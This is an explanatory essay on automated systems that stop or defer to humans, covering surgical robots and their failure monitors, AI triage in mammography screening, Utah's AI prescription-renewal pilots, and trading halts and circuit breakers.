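In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot sharing control with a surgeon completed an appendix removal in three of four live rabbits. The software meant to recognise the phase of the operation failed with the endoscope (the camera inside the body) used in the experiment. The same kind of distribution shift caused the glaucoma systems to fail when the camera changed. The surgeon had to specify the phase throughout the operation instead, which is safer than relying on the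 software to detect its own failure. Training beforehand on tissue outside the body did not change any of the robot's decisions in the live animals, so success on such tissue may be a weak guide to live surgery.

In a few research robots, control shifts between the robot and the surgeon according to how certain the system is. The systematic review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* gives the example of STAR, which stitches soft tissue.

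*Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a low-confidence halt. The robot steers a thin guidewire through the veins of the brain, so far only in simulations and plastic models. A separate program estimates the chance that the attempt will fail within the next 20 control steps, about 2.7 seconds in the simulation. At 50%, a warning appears on the screen. If the estimate stays above 80% for six steps in a row, the robot pulls the wire back for ten steps.

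In simulation, this program caught at least 99.3% of failures, with false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of cases. It was less reliable on the physical robot, which reached its target in 14 of 20 runs. The estimated risk rose before the failures but was also high during some successful runs. Robertshaw and colleagues present the automatic withdrawal as a proof of concept, not a validated safety system.

A robot's own uncertainty may also be the wrong thing to measure. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a monitor on recordings of successful tasks, such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue. The monitor compares what the camera shows with what the robot's commands should have produced. They set its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using the highest score from 19 successful runs. With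 a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 95.6% of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs.

Checking for disagreement between three copies of the robot's control model detected only 32.2% of the same failures. When simulated blood covered the camera view, this method caught 3 of 40 failures, while the monitor caught all 40. The copies may all have produced the same wrong movement. The result strongly supports monitoring what the robot does, though it comes from simulations and synthetic tissue. With a fixed camera, the monitor caught only 46.2% of failures.

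Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance in a long operation. If each of 17 steps had a separate 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 35% of flawless operations would have at least one. When Huang and colleagues trained the monitor from four different starting points, the average false-alarm rate was 4.7%, which would raise the figure to 56%. By comparison, 2.45% of da Vinci procedures in 2022 had any system message. Surgeons who had to take over needlessly in a third or more of their operations might well switch the monitor off.

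### Before the incision

The danger of a stop depends on the fallback state, and so on what the instruments are doing at the time. If the robot stops before the first incision, staff can repair it, use another method or postpone the operation. A postponement can still matter to someone who needs surgery urgently, but staff usually have time to decide what to do.

Alemzadeh and colleagues found 1,019 malfunctions that staff had noticed before the operation began. Surgeons rescheduled 20 of these operations and converted two to non-robotic surgery. Stopping at this point does little harm, so under Chow's rule the confidence threshold should be high. A robot that doesn't recognise the patient's anatomy on a scan, for example, should not start.

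Checks at this stage can catch a problem when it is easiest to deal with, but they are useful only if a failed check stops the robot. Areazine's *Intuitive Surgical Recalls da Vinci X, Xi, and 5 Surgical Systems* reports a recall of 219 da Vinci systems because of a software error that could let arms stay in use after they had failed a diagnostic test for bent or misaligned parts.

### During dissection

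In dissection, the surgeon separates the tissue to be removed from the tissue around it. If the robot freezes at this stage and nothing is bleeding, the patient can probably wait a few minutes. The main drawbacks are the extra time under anaesthetic and the risks of conversion if the robot doesn't start working again.

An operation on a live pig gives some idea of how long a stall can last. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a veterinarian using a remotely controlled robot to free the animal's gallbladder. The robot stalled for 3.7 minutes of the 32.5-minute session, until its software was restarted. The researchers excluded the stall from their analysis of the robot's movements, which was reasonable for that purpose but would be a serious omission in a safety study.

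Freezing can still harm the patient, because an instrument may be pulling on tissue and the patient's breathing moves that tissue against a rigid arm. If the robot still works, it might be better for it to ease the tension, keep the camera picture and give the surgeon control at once. The surgeon should also be told which step the robot was on and why it stopped.

### With a vessel open

Once a vessel is bleeding, waiting is dangerous, but the surgeon sits away from the patient and the robot's arms block access to the body. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to remove the robot quickly. In one hospital's protocol, the surgeon or anaesthetist calls "Emergency undock" and every member of the team has a set task. Practice on a mannequin cut the undocking time from three minutes to 40 seconds. A patient losing 150 millilitres of blood a minute would then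 lose 100 millilitres during undocking instead of 450.

The right fallback depends on what the robot is holding. If its jaws are closed on the bleeding vessel, they should stay closed while the surgeon takes over. Pulling back, as the guidewire robot does, would make the bleeding worse. If the robot isn't holding the vessel but has a clip ready, placing the clip may be safer than stopping, even if the robot is unsure enough that it should have stopped five minutes earlier. That depends on how quickly the surgeon can take control and what a misplaced clip would damage.

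Designers can avoid some of these choices by how they order the steps. In the gallbladder procedure, the robot clips the vessel before cutting it. If it stops between the two steps, the vessel is closed and intact, and the surgeon can inspect it without hurrying. Designers should therefore set the highest confidence threshold just before the cut. After the cut, low confidence should still trigger an alert to the surgeon, but the robot should keep any bleeding under control until the surgeon has taken over.

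## Do patients do better when a system passes hard cases to a clinician?

A mammogram or a repeat prescription can usually wait for a person, so stopping is much less dangerous than in surgery. The value of deferring depends mainly on whether the clinician handles the case better than the machine would have. In large trials of breast screening, programmes that used AI to sort the scans found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but much of that gain probably came from alerts about suspicious scans rather than from deferral. An experiment with hospital clinicians also suggests that people make different mistakes when they know a machine has deferred to them.

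### One mammogram

The German screening programme takes two X-ray images of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a senior colleague. If they are still concerned, the programme recalls the woman for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system from the German company Vara fits into this process. The system scores each woman's scan from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most suspicious. Suppose it treats scores below 0.2 as clearly normal and scores above 0.95 as clearly suspicious.

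If a scan scores 0.05, a "normal" tag appears beside it in the radiologist's worklist. If it scores 0.98, the radiologist first reads it without help. If the radiologist then finds nothing, an alert called the safety net marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. If a scan scores 0.5, the system defers by showing neither a tag nor an alert, and the radiologists decide for themselves. Vara set the thresholds so that about 60% of scans would be tagged normal, 1.5% would trigger the safety net, and almost 40% would be deferred.

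Radiologists still read every scan in this version. In a more automated version, no radiologist would see the scan that scored 0.05, and the system would report it as clear.

### The screening trials

Researchers first tested this design on old scans. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a study by Christian Leibig of Vara and colleagues that drew on 1,193,197 mammography examinations. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the combination of AI and radiologist caught 89.8% of cancers in the test scans and correctly cleared 94.4% of healthy women. The figures were 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist working alone, and 84.6% and 91.3% for the AI alone. But *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, notes that the decision-referral model used only the first radiologist's reading,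 while the German programme normally uses two.

Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, used past cases to learn whether to rely on the AI or the clinician. Studies that reuse old records this way assume that a radiologist would read a scan passed on by the AI exactly as they first read it without AI.

In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues studied Vara's system in everyday use among 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

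Deferral probably explains little of the extra detection. The safety net, which is triggered when the system is confident that something is wrong, led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group. That is about 0.8 per 1,000, which is most of the difference between the groups. The sorting mainly saved time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net.

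PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these scans in the AI group, about one in 7,700. When Eisemann and colleagues modelled a programme that left such scans unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. The scans tagged normal may have contained more than 20 cancers, because the radiologists could see the tag and may have looked less carefully. Any cancers they missed would appear only in later follow-up.

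The study has other weaknesses. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the other group had 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a placebo analysis that correctly showed almost no effect, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. This early form has not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have harmed the woman.

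*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the trial's earlier figures for detection and recalls.

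A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further and tested a method in which radiologists did not read the scans that the AI rated low-risk. It applied both this method and the standard one to the same 31,301 women, so radiologists using the standard method still read the scans that the AI had cleared.

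| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) | Elías-Cabot's trial (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads scans the AI rates low-risk | Two radiologists | One radiologist | Nobody |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 5.7 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Change in recalls | 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000 | 20 to 22 per 1,000 | Up 14.8% |

The MASAI figures in the table cover the first 80,033 women. All three programmes found about one extra cancer per 1,000, even though they treated low-risk scans very differently. This also suggests the gain comes mostly from help with suspicious scans.

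MASAI gives the best evidence on missed cancers because the researchers followed the women for two years. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women both ways.

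In the Spanish trial, AI cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, but recalls rose too much to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than normal screening. On three-dimensional mammograms, the workload fell by 65.5% while detection and recalls stayed about the same. This is good evidence that a system can clear many easy scans without a person, at least with that software and those machines.

The right threshold can differ between sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the thresholds. Results also depend on the workflow. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one modelled way of using AI as the second reader would have cut the workload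 by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening found, while another would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The program covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

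Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. If the software can't match the name or read the prescription, it displays a message that it can't help, with an email address for technical support. The patient still has no medicine when the system abstains in this way.

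If the photograph is clear, the software checks a national prescription database. A more recent prescription with a different dose sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests. It must pass the patient to a doctor if:

- the information conflicts;
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines;
- the patient may have a complication from the drug;
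- the case is more complex than certain "predetermined safety thresholds", which the escalation rules don't specify.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one.

Most of these triggers concern the facts of the case and don't require the AI to estimate its own confidence. That should make them more predictable than leaving the choice to a language model, given how often Yang and Wu's three models disagreed. But a trigger can act only on information the system has. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, their answers may not contradict each other, and the AI may renew a drug that has become dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot.

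Deferral can also do more harm here than in screening. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, which people with an irregular heartbeat take to prevent strokes. If the AI defers a renewal on Friday evening and no doctor looks at it until Monday, a patient who has run out could go several days without protection. The system should therefore account for how many tablets the patient has left.

A doctor must approve every renewal for Doctronic's first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each decision afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

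The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the request to suspend it because doctors were still approving every renewal in April (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" in a comparison of the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians.

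Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. It is unclear what would make the system refer a patient to a doctor. Utah said in its Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026) that it was also bringing in outside evaluators for its AI programme.

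These early stages are too small to rule out rare harm. If an AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 500, there is a 61% chance that it will make none with Doctronic's first 250 patients and an 82% chance that it will make none with Nolla's first 100. The chances fall to 8% for 1,250 patients and 37% for 500. Nolla's smaller numbers are easier to defend because an unsuitable acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

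Sampling can miss mistakes as well. If Doctronic's AI makes ten bad renewals in a month and doctors check a random 10% of all renewals, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. If they check 5%, the chance is about 60%.

### Whether the clinician does better

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians respond when an AI defers to them. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these, or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

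Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the researchers hid the predictions they knew to be wrong, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions whose predictions they hid or would have hidden.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
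|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians did worse when they saw wrong predictions, which is the usual sign of automation bias. Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. They may also have focused on the conditions that did have a visible prediction. For example, if the AI predicts pneumonia and defers on heart failure, a clinician might treat the pneumonia and give too little thought to heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

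The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed. They were also answering an online survey rather than treating real patients. On the other hand, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would still show some of the wrong ones.

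This result matters for Chow's rule, which depends on the clinician's error rate on deferred cases. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of being right. If clinicians are right 62% of the time, the machine should defer, leaving aside any delay. If receiving a deferred case reduces their accuracy to 55%, the machine should decide the case itself. An engineer who measured clinicians only when they worked without AI would set the threshold in the wrong place.

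The AI can also be better than the person on uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* studied 130,838 mammograms from 35,709 patients and compared several ways of dividing the work, including one that gave the AI the final decision on uncertain cases and another that combined its decision with the radiologist's. Every arrangement that used AI improved performance. Unaided radiologists caught 54.8% of cancers and correctly cleared 83.6% of healthy women. With AI, those shares rose to 83.9% and 91.1%. The unaided radiologists caught a smaller share of cancers than ordinary double reading did in MASAI (73.8%), so the gain might be smaller in a good screening programme.

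A separate problem is that clinicians may pay less attention, mostly to cases that the machine has already decided. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias, because a radiologist is less likely to recall a woman whose scan the AI has cleared. The same bias would make a radiologist more likely to miss a cancer that the AI had missed. Similarly, a doctor who has approved 200 correct renewals in a row would be tempted to approve the next one without checking it carefully.

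Automation also changes the radiologists' remaining work. If those in PRAIM's AI group had read only the scans without a "normal" tag, they would have seen about 16 cancers per 1,000 scans instead of 6. Seeing cancer more often might help them stay alert, but they would have fewer easy scans between the difficult ones. Scans tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, and the others took 67. Removing the 59% of scans tagged normal would therefore save only about 46% of the reading time, so cutting radiologists' hours by 59% would leave them too little time for each remaining scan.

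Deferring cases can also become dangerous when there are too few clinicians to review them. Suppose a system defers 400 scans a day and the radiologists can read 350. After 20 working days, 1,000 women are waiting, and some of them have cancer. If the radiologists read faster to keep up, the error rate that justified deferring to them no longer applies.

Loss of skill is harder to measure because it may take years to appear. Radiologists learn what healthy tissue looks like by reading many normal scans, the same scans an automated system would take away from them. The screening trials provide little evidence on this because PRAIM ran for less than two years and the radiologists in MASAI were moderately to highly experienced, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Radiologists who train in a programme that already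 clears most normal scans could develop quite different skills.

### Better handovers

Supporters of deferral can reply that bad handover design causes these problems. Their best evidence is the MASAI trial, in which AI sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and lower-risk scans to one, so the cases most likely to be difficult got more human attention. Screening caught more cancers without more false alarms. But the AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work this way.

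The order in which clinicians see information probably matters too. Vara's safety net appears only after a radiologist has read the scan and found nothing, which limits automation bias because the radiologist has already formed an opinion. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077. They rejected the other 1,156, and only further follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

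Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the harm from deferral. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, deferral raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This evidence is weak because only 78 clinicians had used one, they were more likely to be older and to be physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

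Simply reminding clinicians to make their own assessment is unlikely to be enough. After the three cases without AI and before the six with it, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient. They still missed more treatments. A system might do better if it hid all its predictions whenever it was unsure about one. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. The same may not happen in a hospital.

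Ordinary software problems can also disrupt a handover. Some PRAIM radiologists switched from Vara's software to another program for scans without a "normal" tag, so those scans had no safety net. They switched because Vara's software couldn't enlarge all four images together until Vara added that feature during the study, and because they found it easier to discuss a suspicious scan when everyone had marked it in the same program.

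Utah could easily improve its pilots by having doctors decide some renewals before they see the AI's answer. The state plans to track how often Doctronic's doctors agree with the AI, but a doctor who sees the AI's decision first may agree out of habit. If the doctors decided independently, their agreement would be much better evidence that the AI was right, and the comparison would also show how often they missed something the AI had caught.

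## What happens when trading systems stop?

A trading program that stops can affect people other than its owner, because prices depend on who is willing to trade. In the US share crash of 6 May 2010, many firms' programs paused to protect their owners, and other investors lost most of their buyers.

### Who keeps the risk

A firm can pause its own trading program. Suppose a bank's program holds $10 million of shares when it halts because prices are moving strangely. If the shares fall 3% before anyone restarts it, the bank loses $300,000. Continuing to trade can be worse. In 2012, a faulty program lost Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

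Market makers, firms that earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, try to hold few shares, so they can often stop without risking much. Investors who wanted to sell to them then keep the risk of holding the shares.

A broker or adviser can stop its customers from trading, as Robinhood did in 2021 when it restricted purchases of GameStop and other shares. The customers bear any loss from price changes while they wait.

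An exchange can use a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading for everyone after a large price move. During the pause, all investors keep their holdings, and none can sell ahead of the others. The pause is hardest on people who need cash that day or who bought shares with borrowed money.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened next. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's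 trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it had to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This increased trading volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy E-minis had fallen to about $58 million in total, less than 1% of that morning's level.

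At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to the futures industry body FIA, new orders can arrive during the five seconds, and the exchange can match them with the stop-loss orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

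Meanwhile, the market for individual shares was getting worse. Many market makers and similar firms had programs that paused when prices moved beyond a set limit, so that staff could check what was happening. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades, which could leave the firm with shares it had meant to resell. Some firms resumed trading with less generous offers, and a significant number withdrew completely.

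Investors who had placed orders to sell at the best available price then got whatever price was left. In some cases this was a "stub quote", an offer to buy at an absurd price, such as one cent, that a market maker posts only to meet its duty to quote. That duty has legal exceptions. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

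### Private and shared pauses

Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at about $50, and investors want to sell 6,000. If one market maker stops, the investors still get about $50. If eight stop, only 2,000 shares sell near that price, and the other 4,000 sell for whatever other buyers offer, perhaps $30 or one cent.

None of the eight firms was necessarily careless. Each compared its own possible losses from trading on bad prices with the profit it would miss by stopping for a few minutes. This is Chow's rule applied only to the firm's own costs, which leaves out the sellers' losses. The firms also watch the same prices, so their programs are likely to stop at about the same time.

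If the exchange pauses trading instead, the sellers have to wait too, so no one can sell for a cent. Market makers can check their data, and other investors can see that the price is low and send orders to buy. When trading restarts, there may be enough buyers for all 6,000 shares. If no buyers arrive, the price still falls when trading restarts.

### Did the crash come from a lack of pausing?

Events in the futures market give some support to the argument for pausing that Goukassian's framework draws from the crash. The mutual fund company's program had no rule for slowing down when the price dropped. The company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. A selling program that paused when prices fell sharply would probably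 have done much less damage.

In the share market, however, pausing was a large part of the problem. Each firm that withdrew could have produced an accurate log showing that its program had detected unusual conditions and stopped for a human check. A court might see reasonable care in any one of these logs, even though the pauses together led to other investors' shares selling for a cent.

*The Flash Crash*, a study based on detailed records of E-mini trading, found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and traded in the same way as on the previous three days. They normally hold few contracts for long, so they absorbed little of the selling. By contrast, over 80% of US retail advisers in a June 2010 survey mentioned in the study mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading".

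The evidence that the five-second pause helped is fairly good, though it comes from one event. CME Group noted that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no similar function, kept falling steeply. CME was defending its own system, and the pause might have coincided with the end of the selling. But the mutual fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them in the next few minutes while prices were rising, which makes it more likely that the pause gave buyers time to arrive. According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices also quickly returned to normal, but the number of orders near the current price stayed much lower than before.

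Five seconds is 100 times the 50-millisecond limit that Goukassian's framework sets for pauses in high-frequency trading. A program that paused for 50 milliseconds would have resumed trading in much the same market, unless every other program had paused too.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

US regulators responded to the crash with more shared pauses. A trial of pauses for individual shares began in June 2010, and the SEC approved its replacement, called "limit up-limit down", in May 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how the replacement works. Suppose a share's average price over the last five minutes is $100 and its permitted range is 5% either way. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five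 minutes. At the time, the ranges were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day.

This system had a severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or other assets and trade like a share. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, and the rest averaged more than three each.

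A market maker usually values an ETF from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those prices were missing or out of date. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes into the session, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The unopened shares were trading on other exchanges, but at erratic prices, so the NYSE's safeguard made ETFs harder to value.

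Late openings can't explain everything. Nasdaq opened on time, but a large ETF that follows shares on that exchange still fell much further than the shares did. Gerig and Murphy found that both a surge in trading and a shortage of offers contributed. The quarter of ETFs with the largest surges were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and those with the worst shortages were five times as likely to pause as those with the mildest.

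The rules for restarting then slowed the recovery. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that NYSE Arca, the exchange where many of the funds were listed, limited how far their prices could move when trading resumed. SEC staff thought the limit might have caused further halts. For example, if trading in a fund worth $100 stopped at $60 and each reopening allowed a rise of at most 10%, the fund would need six reopenings to get back to $100.

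Some investors' own safety measures also hurt them. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had placed stop-loss orders to sell their funds after a fall of 15%, but there were so few buyers that the funds sold at about 30% down. By midday, most prices had returned to roughly their pre-market levels, so investors who had done nothing recovered most of their losses.

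The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because it requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and the official index fell only 5.2%. The largest ETF that tracks the index fell 7.8%. The index was still using Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that hadn't opened yet. An AI system has the same weakness if its confidence score stays high after the data have changed, because the number that should trigger the stop is wrong. It is hard to say whether a halt would have been better, because the ETF had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

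### China and the magnet effect

A circuit breaker can give people a reason to sell. If investors expect the market to close when prices have fallen 7%, those who want to sell may rush to do so at 6%, which makes the closure more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The index fell past both levels on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

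The small gap between the two levels was probably a serious mistake. When trading resumed after a 5% fall, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further fall of about 2% would prevent them from selling until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. However, the market was already falling when the halts began, so the rule can't have been the only cause of the decline.

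The pull can also affect rising shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the circuit breaker. Buyers may have hurried for the same reason as sellers, but the evidence is weak because it covers so few shares.

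The United States had an earlier warning about triggers that were too close together. Its first market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997, after the Dow Jones share index fell 350 points, or 4.5%. Trading restarted 30 minutes later, and prices quickly dropped to the next trigger, a total fall of 550 points.

### A model of the rush to sell

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. One version of the argument goes like this:

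1. Some investors are more optimistic than others, so they borrow money to buy more shares. Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares.
2. While the market is open, the optimist can sell some shares if prices start to fall. Once it closes, they are stuck, and a fall of one third would wipe out their $100.
3. As a closure becomes likely, the optimist therefore sells shares to repay the loan.
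4. The buyers are more pessimistic investors, who will pay less, so the price drops.
5. Other investors see this coming and sell earlier, which brings the closure closer.

The model in the 2024 paper predicts that as the market approaches a circuit breaker's trigger, prices become more volatile, large falls become more likely and trading increases. The paper's analysis of real market data supported these predictions. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices.

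In the model, a halt does harm when it prevents people from reducing risks they can't bear, but can do good when it stops them from trading on mistaken beliefs. Chen and colleagues therefore find that halts can leave investors as a whole better or worse off, so the model doesn't imply that exchanges should always stay open. The basic model assumes that a halt lasts for the rest of the day. This fits China's 7% rule well, but investors have much less reason to fear a 15-minute pause.

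Halting trading based on volatility instead of price might reduce the rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, also finds that a price trigger attracts the price towards it, but its model predicts a weaker effect with a volatility trigger. Investors can easily see how far a price is from the 7% trigger, but would probably find it harder to predict when volatility will reach a set level.

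### The halts of March 2020

US rules now pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. After the first pause, the index must therefore fall another 6 percentage points to trigger the second and 13 to close the market. As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the index reached the 7% level on four days (MWCB Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

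| Date | Halt began | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended lower than when the halt began. The halts may still have done their job, because a circuit breaker is supposed to prevent disorderly trading rather than falling prices, and investors in March 2020 had good reasons to think companies were worth less. The index also never fell 13%, so there was no second halt as there had been in China.

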